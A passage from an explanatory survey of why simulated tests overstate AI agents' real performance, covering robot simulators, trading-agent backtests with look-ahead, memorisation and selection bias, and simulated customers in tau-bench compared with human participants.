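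The evidence for this is thin. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), four policies trained on real data scored slightly higher in simulation on three of four tasks. But that simulator is learned, and learned simulators may have their own source of optimism. Hickok cites work in which released models of this kind often predicted success for attempts that had failed. In *WorldComposer* (2026), simulated and real scores were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.91. A proper test would run a policy trained on real data and one trained on simulated data in both simulation and the real world. Hickok trained such a pair but ran each only in the setting where it was trained.

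### Whether a more accurate simulator is always better

A good deal of evidence suggests that developers should make their simulators as accurate as they can. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5% of the triangles in their scanned room, the SRCC fell by 23%. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found an SRCC of −0.475 between a general-purpose simulated benchmark and real robots, meaning better simulated scores tended to go with worse real ones. The SRCC was 0.895 when the simulations copied the real tasks.

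Kadian and colleagues got their best predictions from a simulator setting with no motor noise, even though real motors are noisy. They had based their noise model on motion-capture measurements of the same kind of robot, and concluded that it may not have matched conditions in their room. Adding a real feature to a simulator can make its predictions worse if the feature is modeled slightly wrong.

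Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, go further and stop treating accuracy as the goal. Write θ for the simulator's settings, and π<sub>θ</sub> for the policy that training produces in a simulator with those settings. They look for

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \; J_{\text{real}}(\pi_\theta)$$

The best simulator is the one that trains the best policy for the real environment. The method trains a policy in simulation, runs it in the real environment, calculates how a small change in each simulator setting would have altered the policy, and adjusts the settings to improve real performance.

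In one demonstration by Anand and colleagues, a small quadcopter has to hover at a given point. The simulator started with half the true mass of 33 grams, and a policy trained there hovered in the wrong place. After tuning, the policy was close to optimal, even though the simulated mass had settled at a value that was still wrong. This was an easy test, because hovering needs only a small correction and the "real" quadcopter was a second copy of the simulator with the correct mass. Anand and colleagues add that when several simulators train equally good policies, a developer can pick the one that best matches reality.

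Their result applies to training, not testing. To train the best policy, a simulator must have the same best action as reality in every situation, but it need not value that action correctly. A simulator that doubled every reward would meet this condition and still produce scores twice as high as the real ones. Forecasting a success rate requires a simulator that is accurate about whatever determines success, such as the weight of Hickok's bin.

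*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) tests each skill in many varied, automatically generated scenes, which are harder to overfit than a faithful copy of a real room. The stated reason is that even small differences between a replica and the real room can mislead a developer who keeps tuning against the replica.

A simulator can save real-world work even when its scores don't predict real performance. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy in simulation for a robot arm to push a puck to a target, and it failed in all six real trials. They then used the simulator to train policies that only explored, by moving the puck around in varied ways. These policies collected enough data on the real arm to train a new policy, and this approach solved the task in all six trials.

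## Trading backtests: future information, missing costs and lucky picks

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past market data and adds up what it would have earned. Banks and funds have long used backtests, and developers now test trading agents the same way. The harness shows the agent the prices and news of a past day, records its orders, and moves on to the next day. The prices come from a real market, but the code around them introduces errors because it determines when the agent sees news, what it pays for a share and which shares it can choose from. Developers add another error when they try many strategies and report only the best.

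Besides the plain return, most backtests report a Sharpe ratio, which divides the reward by the size of the swings:

$$SR = \frac{\bar r - r_f}{\sigma}$$

Here *r̄* is the strategy's average return, *r<sub>f</sub>* is the return on a safe investment such as US Treasury bills, and σ is the standard deviation of the strategy's returns. People usually quote an annual ratio, which is the daily ratio multiplied by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. *TradingAgents* (2024), a paper on a team of language-model agents that trade shares, counts a ratio above 2 as very good and above 3 as excellent.

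### A headline five minutes after the close

The New York stock market closes at 16:00. Suppose a company announces at 16:05 that its profit beat analysts' estimates, and its shares, which closed at $100, open the next morning at $103. A developer with one file of headlines and another of daily prices will often join the two by date, which puts the headline in the same row as the $100 closing price. In the backtest, the strategy buys at $100 because of the headline and gains 3% by morning. Nobody could have made that trade, because the headline didn't exist at 16:00. A trader who read it that evening and bought when the market next opened would have paid $103. This error is a form of look-ahead, the use of information that did not exist at the simulated moment.

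Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its forecast, and bets against it after a miss or a cut. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade when Wang matched 2026 headlines to trades by date and ran each trade from one close to the next. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when Wang released each headline at its minute of publication and traded at the next open. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points under the first method and lost 8.3 under the second. Without them, the rule would have lost money under the first method too.

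Seeing the news early produces this false gain only if the harness also lets the strategy trade at the old price. Wang gave agents built on two language models the evening's headlines before they decided, but still filled their orders at the next open. Their returns fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +1.9, so the early news gave them no measurable advantage.

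Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, compared five such mistakes by adding them one at a time to a clean backtest. The clean version calculates its signals from prices up to the close and buys at the next open. For a simple linear forecasting model trading large US shares, with a five-day horizon, it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.68. The mistakes changed that ratio as follows:

| Mistake added to the clean backtest | Change in Sharpe ratio |
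|---|---|
| Rolling averages include days after the decision | +19.43 |
| The strategy buys at the open using that whole day's prices | +21.65 |
| Data are rescaled with statistics from the full period | 0.00 |
| Links between shares are estimated partly from later returns | −0.05 |
| The strategy buys at the same close its signal uses | −0.03 |

The pattern was similar for most of the other models and for Chinese shares. A Sharpe ratio of 20 is so implausibly high that an experienced trader would immediately look for a bug. A leak that affects only some trades, such as the one from Wang's evening headlines, can produce a believable profit, so it is more likely to go unnoticed.

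Buying at the close barely distorted the result of this test, although the false gain in Wang's test depended on it. Zhang and colleagues calculated their signal from prices up to 16:00, so buying at 16:00 was only an instant too early. Wang's rule, by contrast, bought at 16:00 on news that came out later and moved the price overnight.

Wang also built an automatic check for look-ahead. It takes a finished run, replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, and rebuilds what the agent would have seen up to that day. If anything in that earlier material changes, future information has leaked into it. Wang tested the check by planting 48 leaks. It missed 12 at first because the agents made decisions only every fifth trading day and the chosen days often fell between those days. Once Wang moved the chosen days to decision days, the check caught all 48.

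When a timestamp was doubtful, Wang's harness showed the item late. For example, it treated a headline with a date but no time as published at the end of that day. This makes the test slightly too hard for an agent that could have read the headline that morning.

### What the model remembers

Checks on the harness cannot detect information already stored in the model. Text from 2025 includes accounts of the 2022 markets, so a language model trained on it may have memorised which shares rose. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. They gave the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, the correlation fell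 to 0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, showed almost no recall of 2022.

It is less clear how much this memory raises trading returns. Wang had each model trade the same periods both with real names and with companies, dates and price levels disguised. The runs with real names returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but they also held more of the market. Showing Luna the names did not improve its forecasts.

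Memory mattered more in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), where Wang tested agents that traded just before companies announced their earnings. Given only the ticker symbol and dates, Luna correctly predicted the direction of 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% after it. A Gemini-based agent that saw the company's name earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before its cutoff and lost 25.5 after it. Models may recall the outcome of an earnings announcement more easily than a share's movement over an ordinary week because an announcement is a single, widely reported event.

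*Profit Mirage*, which Sury describes in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found larger effects. Even the best agents lost at least half of their performance when the test moved past the models' training cutoffs. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that the market also changes after the cutoff, so a fall in returns doesn't prove that the model was remembering. A blind run avoids this problem by replaying the same market, but the disguise can fail. For example, an agent that sees shares fall by a third in 23 trading days may well work out that it is March 2020.

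### Market exposure mistaken for skill

Suppose an agent keeps half its money in shares during a year in which the market rises 12%. It will earn about 6% even if it picks the shares at random. That 6% comes from the agent's exposure to the market, meaning how strongly its returns follow the market's. An agent can also be exposed to a style, such as fast-growing companies or recent winners. Alpha is the return left over once these exposures are accounted for, and investors treat it as the measure of skill. Wang estimated it from each run's daily returns with a standard regression:

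$$r_t - r_{f,t} = \alpha + \beta_1 M_t + \beta_2 S_t + \beta_3 G_t + \beta_4 W_t + \varepsilon_t$$

*M* is the market's return above Treasury bills. *S*, *G* and *W* are the extra returns of small companies, growth companies and recent winners. The βs are the agent's exposures to these four returns, α is its alpha, and ε is noise.

Wang ran six models through the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and market and style exposure made up 78% of the return in the median run. A single run is weak evidence because a year of daily returns leaves a standard error of about 7 percentage points on the yearly alpha, so an agent would need to beat the return from its exposures by roughly 14 percentage points a year to reach significance. The average alpha over all runs is more informative, at −2.3%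 a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

Wang also replaced each stock the agents traded with a random one from the same industry on the same day. Against these random choices, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. All six models were small or mid-sized and made each decision in a single call without tools, so a stronger model with better information might do better.

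The backtest is accurate in the sense that the agent would have earned the return from its exposures. But a buyer would be wrong to treat that return as a forecast, because next year's market may fall. Exposure can also make an agent look better than it is in a falling market. In 2022, all six models lost less than a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, mainly because they kept much of their money in cash.

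The list of shares in a backtest can contain future information even when the agent sees no headline early. Wang's harness uses 56 companies that are among the largest today, so it leaves out companies that shrank or failed after 2020, an error known as survivorship bias. An investor who held all 56 in equal amounts through 2020 would have gained 40.1%, against 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in FinCon, a trading system that considered a share for its portfolio only if more than 800 news articles covered it over the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have known at the start of the test which shares would qualify. The effect on FinCon's returns is unknown.

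### Spread, fees and market impact

Even a strategy that uses only past information can look better than it is if the backtest leaves out trading costs. The lowest price at which someone will sell a share is slightly above the highest price at which someone will buy it, and the difference is called the spread. A trader who buys at $100.05 and immediately sells at $99.95 loses 10 cents a share, before broker and exchange fees.

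Large orders have a further cost called market impact. A big purchase uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up while the trader is still buying. A recorded price can't react to an order that nobody placed at the time, so a simple backtest lets the agent buy any amount at the historical price. Wang's harness adds an estimate from the square-root rule:

$$\text{impact} \approx \sigma_{\text{day}} \sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

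σ<sub>day</sub> is the share's daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns), *Q* is the size of the order and *V* is the average amount traded per day. For a share with 2% daily volatility and an order of 1% of daily volume, the impact is 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%, or 20 basis points. If $1 billion of the share changes hands each day, the order is worth $10 million and its impact costs $20,000. An order four times as large has twice the impact per dollar, so the total cost is eight times as high, at $160,000. A $10,000 order in the same share would have an impact of less than one basis point. A backtest with a small account can therefore be accurate about its own trades and still mislead a fund that wants to run the same strategy with a thousand times the money.

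Small costs add up when an agent trades often. *SHARP* (2026), which develops a trading agent that follows written scoring rules, found that random daily trading at a cost of 5 basis points per trade lost about 8% in 122 days. An agent that broke even in that test would have done much better than chance, and a backtest without costs would leave out the whole 8%. Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of each headline's positivity did predict the next day's returns slightly, but trading on them meant replacing 82% of the top-rated shares every day. A cost of 2.7 basis points for each purchase or sale would have wiped out the profit.

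The TradingAgents system shows how much a result can depend on the test. Its developers tested it over three months and obtained a Sharpe ratio above the range they expected. They checked the calculation and attributed the ratio to a period with few losses. Xu and colleagues cite a later reproduction that used five shares over a year. Trading costs reduced its Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22, but they can't account for the much larger drop from the original test, which covered a different and shorter period.

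Trading costs hurt strategies less when they trade less. In *AEL* (2026), which tests agents that revise their own methods as they go, raising the cost from zero to 20 basis points lowered the main agent's Sharpe ratio by about 0.8, but the ratio stayed above 1.3. The experimenters subtracted the costs from trades already made, so the agent could not respond by trading less.

### The best of a hundred strategies without skill

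As proved earlier, the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. Trading scores are very noisy. For a strategy with little or no skill, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1/√*T* after *T* years of data, so it is about 1 after one year and 2 after three months. In Wang's results, the typical run covered about a year, and the 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio was 3.9 units wide, as expected from a standard error of 1.

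Suppose a developer tries *N* independent strategies, none of which has any skill. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, give an approximation for the expected Sharpe ratio of the best one:

$$SR_{\max} \approx s\,(0.423\,z_1 + 0.577\,z_2)$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the strategies. A standard normal variable exceeds *z*<sub>1</sub> with probability 1/*N* and *z*<sub>2</sub> with probability 1/(2.718 × *N*). For *N* = 100, *z*<sub>1</sub> is 2.33, *z*<sub>2</sub> is 2.68, and the bracket is about 2.5. With one year of data, the best of 100 worthless strategies should have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5, which is "very good" on the scale in *TradingAgents*. With three months of data, it should be about 5.

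An outsider cannot make this correction without knowing *N*. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) complain in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that financial analysts rarely report how many versions they tried. Counting is even harder with language-model agents. Xu and colleagues give the example of a developer who tries four prompts with three memory settings and runs each combination five times. The developer is choosing from 12 options when picking the combination with the best average, or from 60 when picking the best single run, although the runs are not independent because they share the same market history.

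The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) measures whether the winner did better than luck would predict. It uses the expected maximum from the formula above as a hurdle, *SR*<sub>0</sub>:

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\widehat{SR}+\frac{g_4-1}{4}\widehat{SR}^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, *n* is the number of daily returns, and both Sharpe ratios are daily. The skewness *g*<sub>3</sub> and kurtosis *g*<sub>4</sub> describe the shape of the return distribution and make the test stricter for a strategy that earns small, steady gains and occasionally suffers a large loss. The result, between 0 and 1, can be read as the confidence that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above the hurdle.

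Suppose the best of 100 strategies has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 3.0 over one year, with normally distributed returns. If the developer had tried only that strategy, the hurdle would be zero and the formula would give 0.999. With a hurdle of 2.5, it gives only about 0.68. The weak point is *N*, the number of independent tries. A hundred near-identical prompts amount to fewer than a hundred independent tries, and counting the prompts doesn't show how many fewer.

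Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, propose a measure that avoids estimating *N*. A developer lines up the returns of every strategy tried and cuts the history into an even number of blocks. The developer picks the strategy that performs best on half of the blocks, then ranks it against the others on the remaining half, and repeats this for every way of dividing the blocks in half. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these divisions in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median on the remaining half. It measures how unreliable the choice is. Even when it is low, the chosen strategy may lose money, because all the strategies tried may be bad. Calculating it requires the full returns of the rejected strategies, which developers seldom publish.

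### What published studies of trading agents report

Xu and colleagues examined how 18 papers on language-model trading handled six problems: the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of shares, trading costs, selection among versions, and coverage of different market conditions. No paper fully documented how it handled any of the first five. Four papers, or six according to the review's table, tested at least two distinct market periods and reported the results separately. None of the 18 applied the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of overfitting or any other correction for the number of versions tried. Of the ten papers that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year or more.

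One of the systems, FinMem, has a setting for how much risk it takes. Its developers chose the option that earned the most during the test itself. They repeated their trials five times and ran a significance test, but neither corrects for choosing the setting on the test data.

These findings show that the evidence is incomplete, not that the reported profits are false. The reviewers chose the 18 papers by judgement rather than at random, refined their criteria as they went and did not rerun any system. A paper can also not mention a precaution that its authors took.

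### Backtests compared with later results

Older strategies give better evidence on the size of the error because they have had years to succeed or fail. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 strategies that users had developed on Quantopian, an online platform for amateur and professional traders. Each had at least six months of market data from after its development. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16. The more often developers had backtested a strategy, the further its later performance tended to fall below its backtest.

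So in trading, a simulated score may not even rank strategies correctly, whereas some robot simulators overstate success rates but still rank policies well. The correlation is weak partly because the later results are noisy. A yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a perfect backtest would have predicted those results poorly.

Banks sell clients ready-made strategies that follow fixed formulas. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared the backtests of 215 of these strategies with their later live performance. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio fell from 1.20 in the backtests to 0.31 in live use, and puts the deterioration at 73%. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, an article on risk.net, reports that Sharpe ratios fell by 90% for strategies that banks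 had since withdrawn, so a comparison limited to surviving products would understate the decline.

A strategy can also stop working because other people copy it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated this effect from luck by following 97 published predictors of share returns, such as a share's recent price rise. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares it favoured and betting against the fifth it favoured least. They compared these returns across the years covered by the original study, the years between the end of its data and publication, and the years after publication.

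The average return was 58.2 basis points a month in the original data. It was 15.0 basis points (26%) lower between the end of that data and publication, and 33.7 basis points (58%) lower after publication. Few investors would have known of a predictor before publication, so the 26% drop mostly reflects luck and selection in the original studies. It is an upper limit on their effect, because some traders may have seen early drafts. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. They support this explanation with the finding that returns fell further for shares that are cheap to trade, where copying a strategy is easiest. A backtest on historical prices cannot show the decline caused by copying, because the traders who set those prices had not yet learned of the strategy.

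In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) tested whether a good theory protects against false discoveries. They generated 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using any theory and selected those that had predicted returns in the past. After the original data ended, these ratios kept 51% of their return on average, compared with 53% for published predictors, so expert review made almost no difference. A drop to zero is therefore not inevitable, even for ratios found by blind search. These figures are averages over many predictors, and a developer who picks the single best one can expect a larger drop.

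### Live arenas

A live arena gives agents today's prices and news and records their decisions before anyone knows the outcome, so future information cannot leak into the test and the model's training data cannot contain the outcomes. Most arenas still simulate the trades, though, so they can omit trading costs as easily as a backtest can. Xu and colleagues note that LiveTradeBench, a 50-day arena, leaves out fees and spreads, and that DeepFund leaves out transaction fees. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes Agent Market Arena, where each agent decides once a day whether to buy, sell or hold. The arena's published test covered two stocks and two cryptocurrencies over August and September 2025.

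Each trading day happens only once, so nobody can repeat a live test to see how much of the result was luck. Repeated backtests suggest that luck often accounts for much of it. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst of the six models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A model released next year can't trade live on this year's days, so a live ranking can't compare it directly with today's models.

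Extending a live test improves its precision only slowly. Under the 1/√*T* approximation, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of live trading before its result is two standard errors above zero, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years. A 50-day test has a standard error of more than 2, so it can detect only extremely good or extremely bad traders. Few developers will keep the same model running for four years, and by then other traders may have found the same strategy.

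Running more agents doesn't solve the problem if they all trade in the same market at the same time. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes one group of agents that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days through 3,505 user-funded accounts. The accounts amount to far fewer than 3,505 independent tests because they all used the same model to trade the same 12 tokens over the same three weeks.

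## Simulated users and tools that are too helpful

A backtest can replay old prices because a small order would hardly have changed them. Replaying an old conversation works much less well because what a customer writes next depends on what the agent just wrote. So tests of customer-service agents usually use a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer.

### A customer with a script

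τ-bench, the test that Yao and colleagues built, contains 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task includes an instruction for the simulator that the agent never receives. One describes a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per order, so the customer can't have both. The instruction settles in advance what happens then: the customer will take whichever option saves more money, but wants to know both amounts.

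A language model, GPT-4 in the original version, writes the customer's messages. It receives this instruction and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls, and it ends the conversation with a stop signal. The grader then checks that the bottle's return is the only change in the records and that the agent's messages contain both amounts.

Earlier tests used recorded conversations, simulated customers that followed fixed rules, or people hired online. A language model can word the same request differently in every run, which lets a developer test whether an agent is consistent. At 2024 prices, the simulated customer also cost only 23 cents per conversation. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected people to need 35 to 40 minutes for four of the retail tasks. At those rates, running all 115 retail tasks eight times would cost about $210 with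 a simulator or take about 140 hours of people's time.

Newer tests, such as the one in *T1-Bench* (2026), also pair the agent with a simulated customer. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor to τ-bench in which the customer has tools too, as in technical support, where both the customer and the agent have to take action.

The grader needs a single correct set of final records, so Yao and colleagues ran each task with a GPT-4 agent and reworded the instruction until it allowed only one outcome. As a result, the simulated customer has a settled preference on every choice that affects the records, while a real customer may not have thought about, for example, which card should receive the refund.

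Some weaknesses of simulators make the test harder. In one of Yao and colleagues' runs, the agent recommended the wrong lamp and the simulated customer approved it without checking its features, a mistake a careful person might have caught. The simulator's design alone therefore doesn't show whether the score will be too high or too low.

### The same agent with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced the simulator with 451 people in the United States, who played the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered the full set, for 495 conversations in total. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and its tools, rules and grader stayed the same. The team then ran the same agent with 31 simulators: 27 general-purpose language models and four specialised ones trained to imitate users or sound human.

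The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with human users. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable one, 14 points higher than with people. The human figure has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so chance can't explain a gap that large. The typical gap is smaller, because 77.8% is the highest of many results. All these figures come from τ-bench's automatic grader, which often disagreed with the participants about whether a task had succeeded.

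The 63.6% is only an estimate of how the agent would do with real customers. A language model screened the conversations, and the team dropped those in which a participant had played the part badly. If careless participants also caused more failures, the screening raised the human figure and made the gap look smaller. Role-playing probably has the opposite effect, because a participant can misread the written task and ask for the wrong thing, whereas real customers at least know what they want.

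### What simulated customers do differently

Zhou and colleagues counted several habits in the customers' messages, mostly by matching words and patterns:

| Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that change course or propose an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
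| Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Share of all the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% (GPT-5-mini, on 50 tasks) |

One task, returning an air purifier, shows how these habits help the agent. The human customer gave only a name and postcode when asked for identification, and was unsure which order to return. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences and finished in three turns, confirming the item, order number and refund method in one message.

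When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip. Zhou and colleagues see this lack of pushback as one reason simulated customers are easy to serve. The evidence for missing pushback is weaker than the evidence for politeness, because the counts cover all messages, not just those that follow an agent's error. Pushback can also help the agent, since an agent told it has the wrong booking can still correct itself.

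No experiment in the study changed one habit at a time, so the link between these habits and the higher scores is an inference. The study's own results suggest some caution about it. To measure how well a simulator reproduces success rates, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into difficulty groups and calculated a calibration error, a measure they adapted from Seshadri and colleagues:

$$E = \sum_{b} w_b \,\lvert p_b^{\text{sim}} - p_b^{\text{human}} \rvert$$

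Here *w<sub>b</sub>* is the share of tasks in difficulty group *b*, and the two *p*'s are the agent's success rates in that group with simulated and human customers. Since the formula uses absolute differences, errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Comparing the human groups with each other gave an error of 8.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same error, although it ranked 28th of the 31 simulators on an overall index of resemblance to people. GPT-5.1 came closest to people in its reactions to problems, but its error was 17.2 points. A simulator apparently doesn't have to behave much like a customer to produce about the right success rates, and behaving like one doesn't guarantee them.

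On that index, which combines behaviour, ratings and calibration, people scored 92.7 out of 100 and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models did not always simulate customers more realistically. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older and much weaker Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

Some developers also use the simulator to rate the agent, which is another source of optimism. Compared with the participants, GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher by 18% of the scale on overall performance and by 55% on how human it seemed. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly stricter.

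### Which model plays the customer, and which people it resembles

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that compares two agents' published scores could mistake a 9-point difference between simulators for a difference between agents. The newer simulators may also have seen the tasks in training.

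The team then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many times out of five the agent succeeded when GPT-4o also played the customer, so the simulated average was 50%. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants.

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers understate an agent's success on hard tasks and overstate it on moderately hard ones. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On moderately hard tasks, it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs but 39.0% of the time with Americans.

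Part of that pattern is probably luck, for the same reason that the best of many backtests overstates performance. An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time in the long run will still fail five times in a row about one time in six. The study classified tasks as hardest because they had produced five failures, so the success rate in fresh simulated runs of the same tasks would probably have been above 0%. With only three tasks at each level, the figures for a single level are unreliable. The overall averages are more reliable because errors at the hard and easy ends partly cancel.

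The averages also differed between groups of people. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries:

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Success with people | Simulated average minus human average | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 0.8 points | 13.0 points |
| India | 46.2% | 3.8 points | 18.9 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 6.3 points | 17.6 points |
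| Kenya | 43.5% | 6.5 points | 15.6 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 9.0 points | 18.9 points |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American dialects was, even after the team accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate comes from only 22 people. The study recruited White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, so it can't fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

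On average, the simulator was about right for young White Americans who speak the standard dialect and too optimistic for everyone else in the table. A shop that tests its agent this way could overestimate how well the agent will serve some of its customers.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%. The human customers were ambiguous, misunderstood things or did only part of what the task required. A developer who reads only simulated failures will learn much more about the agent's mistakes than about how it copes with a confused customer. Again, some of the confusion may come from the written tasks.

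Neither study can show whether tests with simulated customers rank agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with real people. Zhou and colleagues also tested a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only with simulated customers.

### Attempts to make simulated customers more realistic

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent scored lower with all four specialised simulators than the 63.6% it achieved with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' limited ability to follow complicated instructions. A simulated customer that loses track of its request can make the task fail whatever the agent does. They reject the alternative explanation that these simulators were the most realistic and the human participants were too easy on the agent.

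They support this with the four models' low scores on the resemblance index, between 46.9 and 67.2. That is weak evidence, since several general-purpose simulators scored just as low. UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent, which is better evidence. If the explanation is right, a simulator's cooperation can raise the score while its incompetence lowers it, so a simulator with both faults could produce a score near the human figure by accident.

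Rewriting the simulator's instructions made some of its behavior more human, but its calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, and the share of words in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the human 32%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer instead of more common. This was a small first attempt, and a better prompt might work.

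Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results when they gave GPT-4o a simpler instruction, to use polite expressions only once or twice per conversation. The agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, close to the 45.2% with American participants. The calibration error shrank for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but grew for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. The small change also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, which is further evidence that those levels were unstable.

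They also tried giving the simulator a name and a home city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. This reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyans by 8.6. Even in the Indian case, the agent's average success with simulated customers rose from 50% to 55.6%, further from the 46.2% with real participants.

### Requests in other languages

All the conversations in both studies were in English. The rise in tool-call errors from English to Chinese, mentioned earlier, comes from a separate study by Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*. They took an English test in which a model reads one request, picks a tool from several and fills in its fields. They had GPT-5 translate the requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language with little training data, and checked the translations by hand. The tools stayed in English. Liu,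 Chen and colleagues list the error rates for all four languages:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Surprisingly, every model made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese. The models seldom copied Igbo words into the tools' English fields, but often copied Chinese ones. More of their Igbo errors came from misunderstanding the request.

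Luo and colleagues confirmed the cause by translating everything except the words that belonged in the fields. Several models, including GPT-5, then made fewer errors than with full translation, and some did as well as in English or better. The team also tried three fixes: telling the model to fill in the fields in English, translating the request before the model read it, and translating the field values after the model filled them in. All three reduced errors in Chinese and Hindi, but none brought them down to the English level. In Igbo they helped little and sometimes made things worse.

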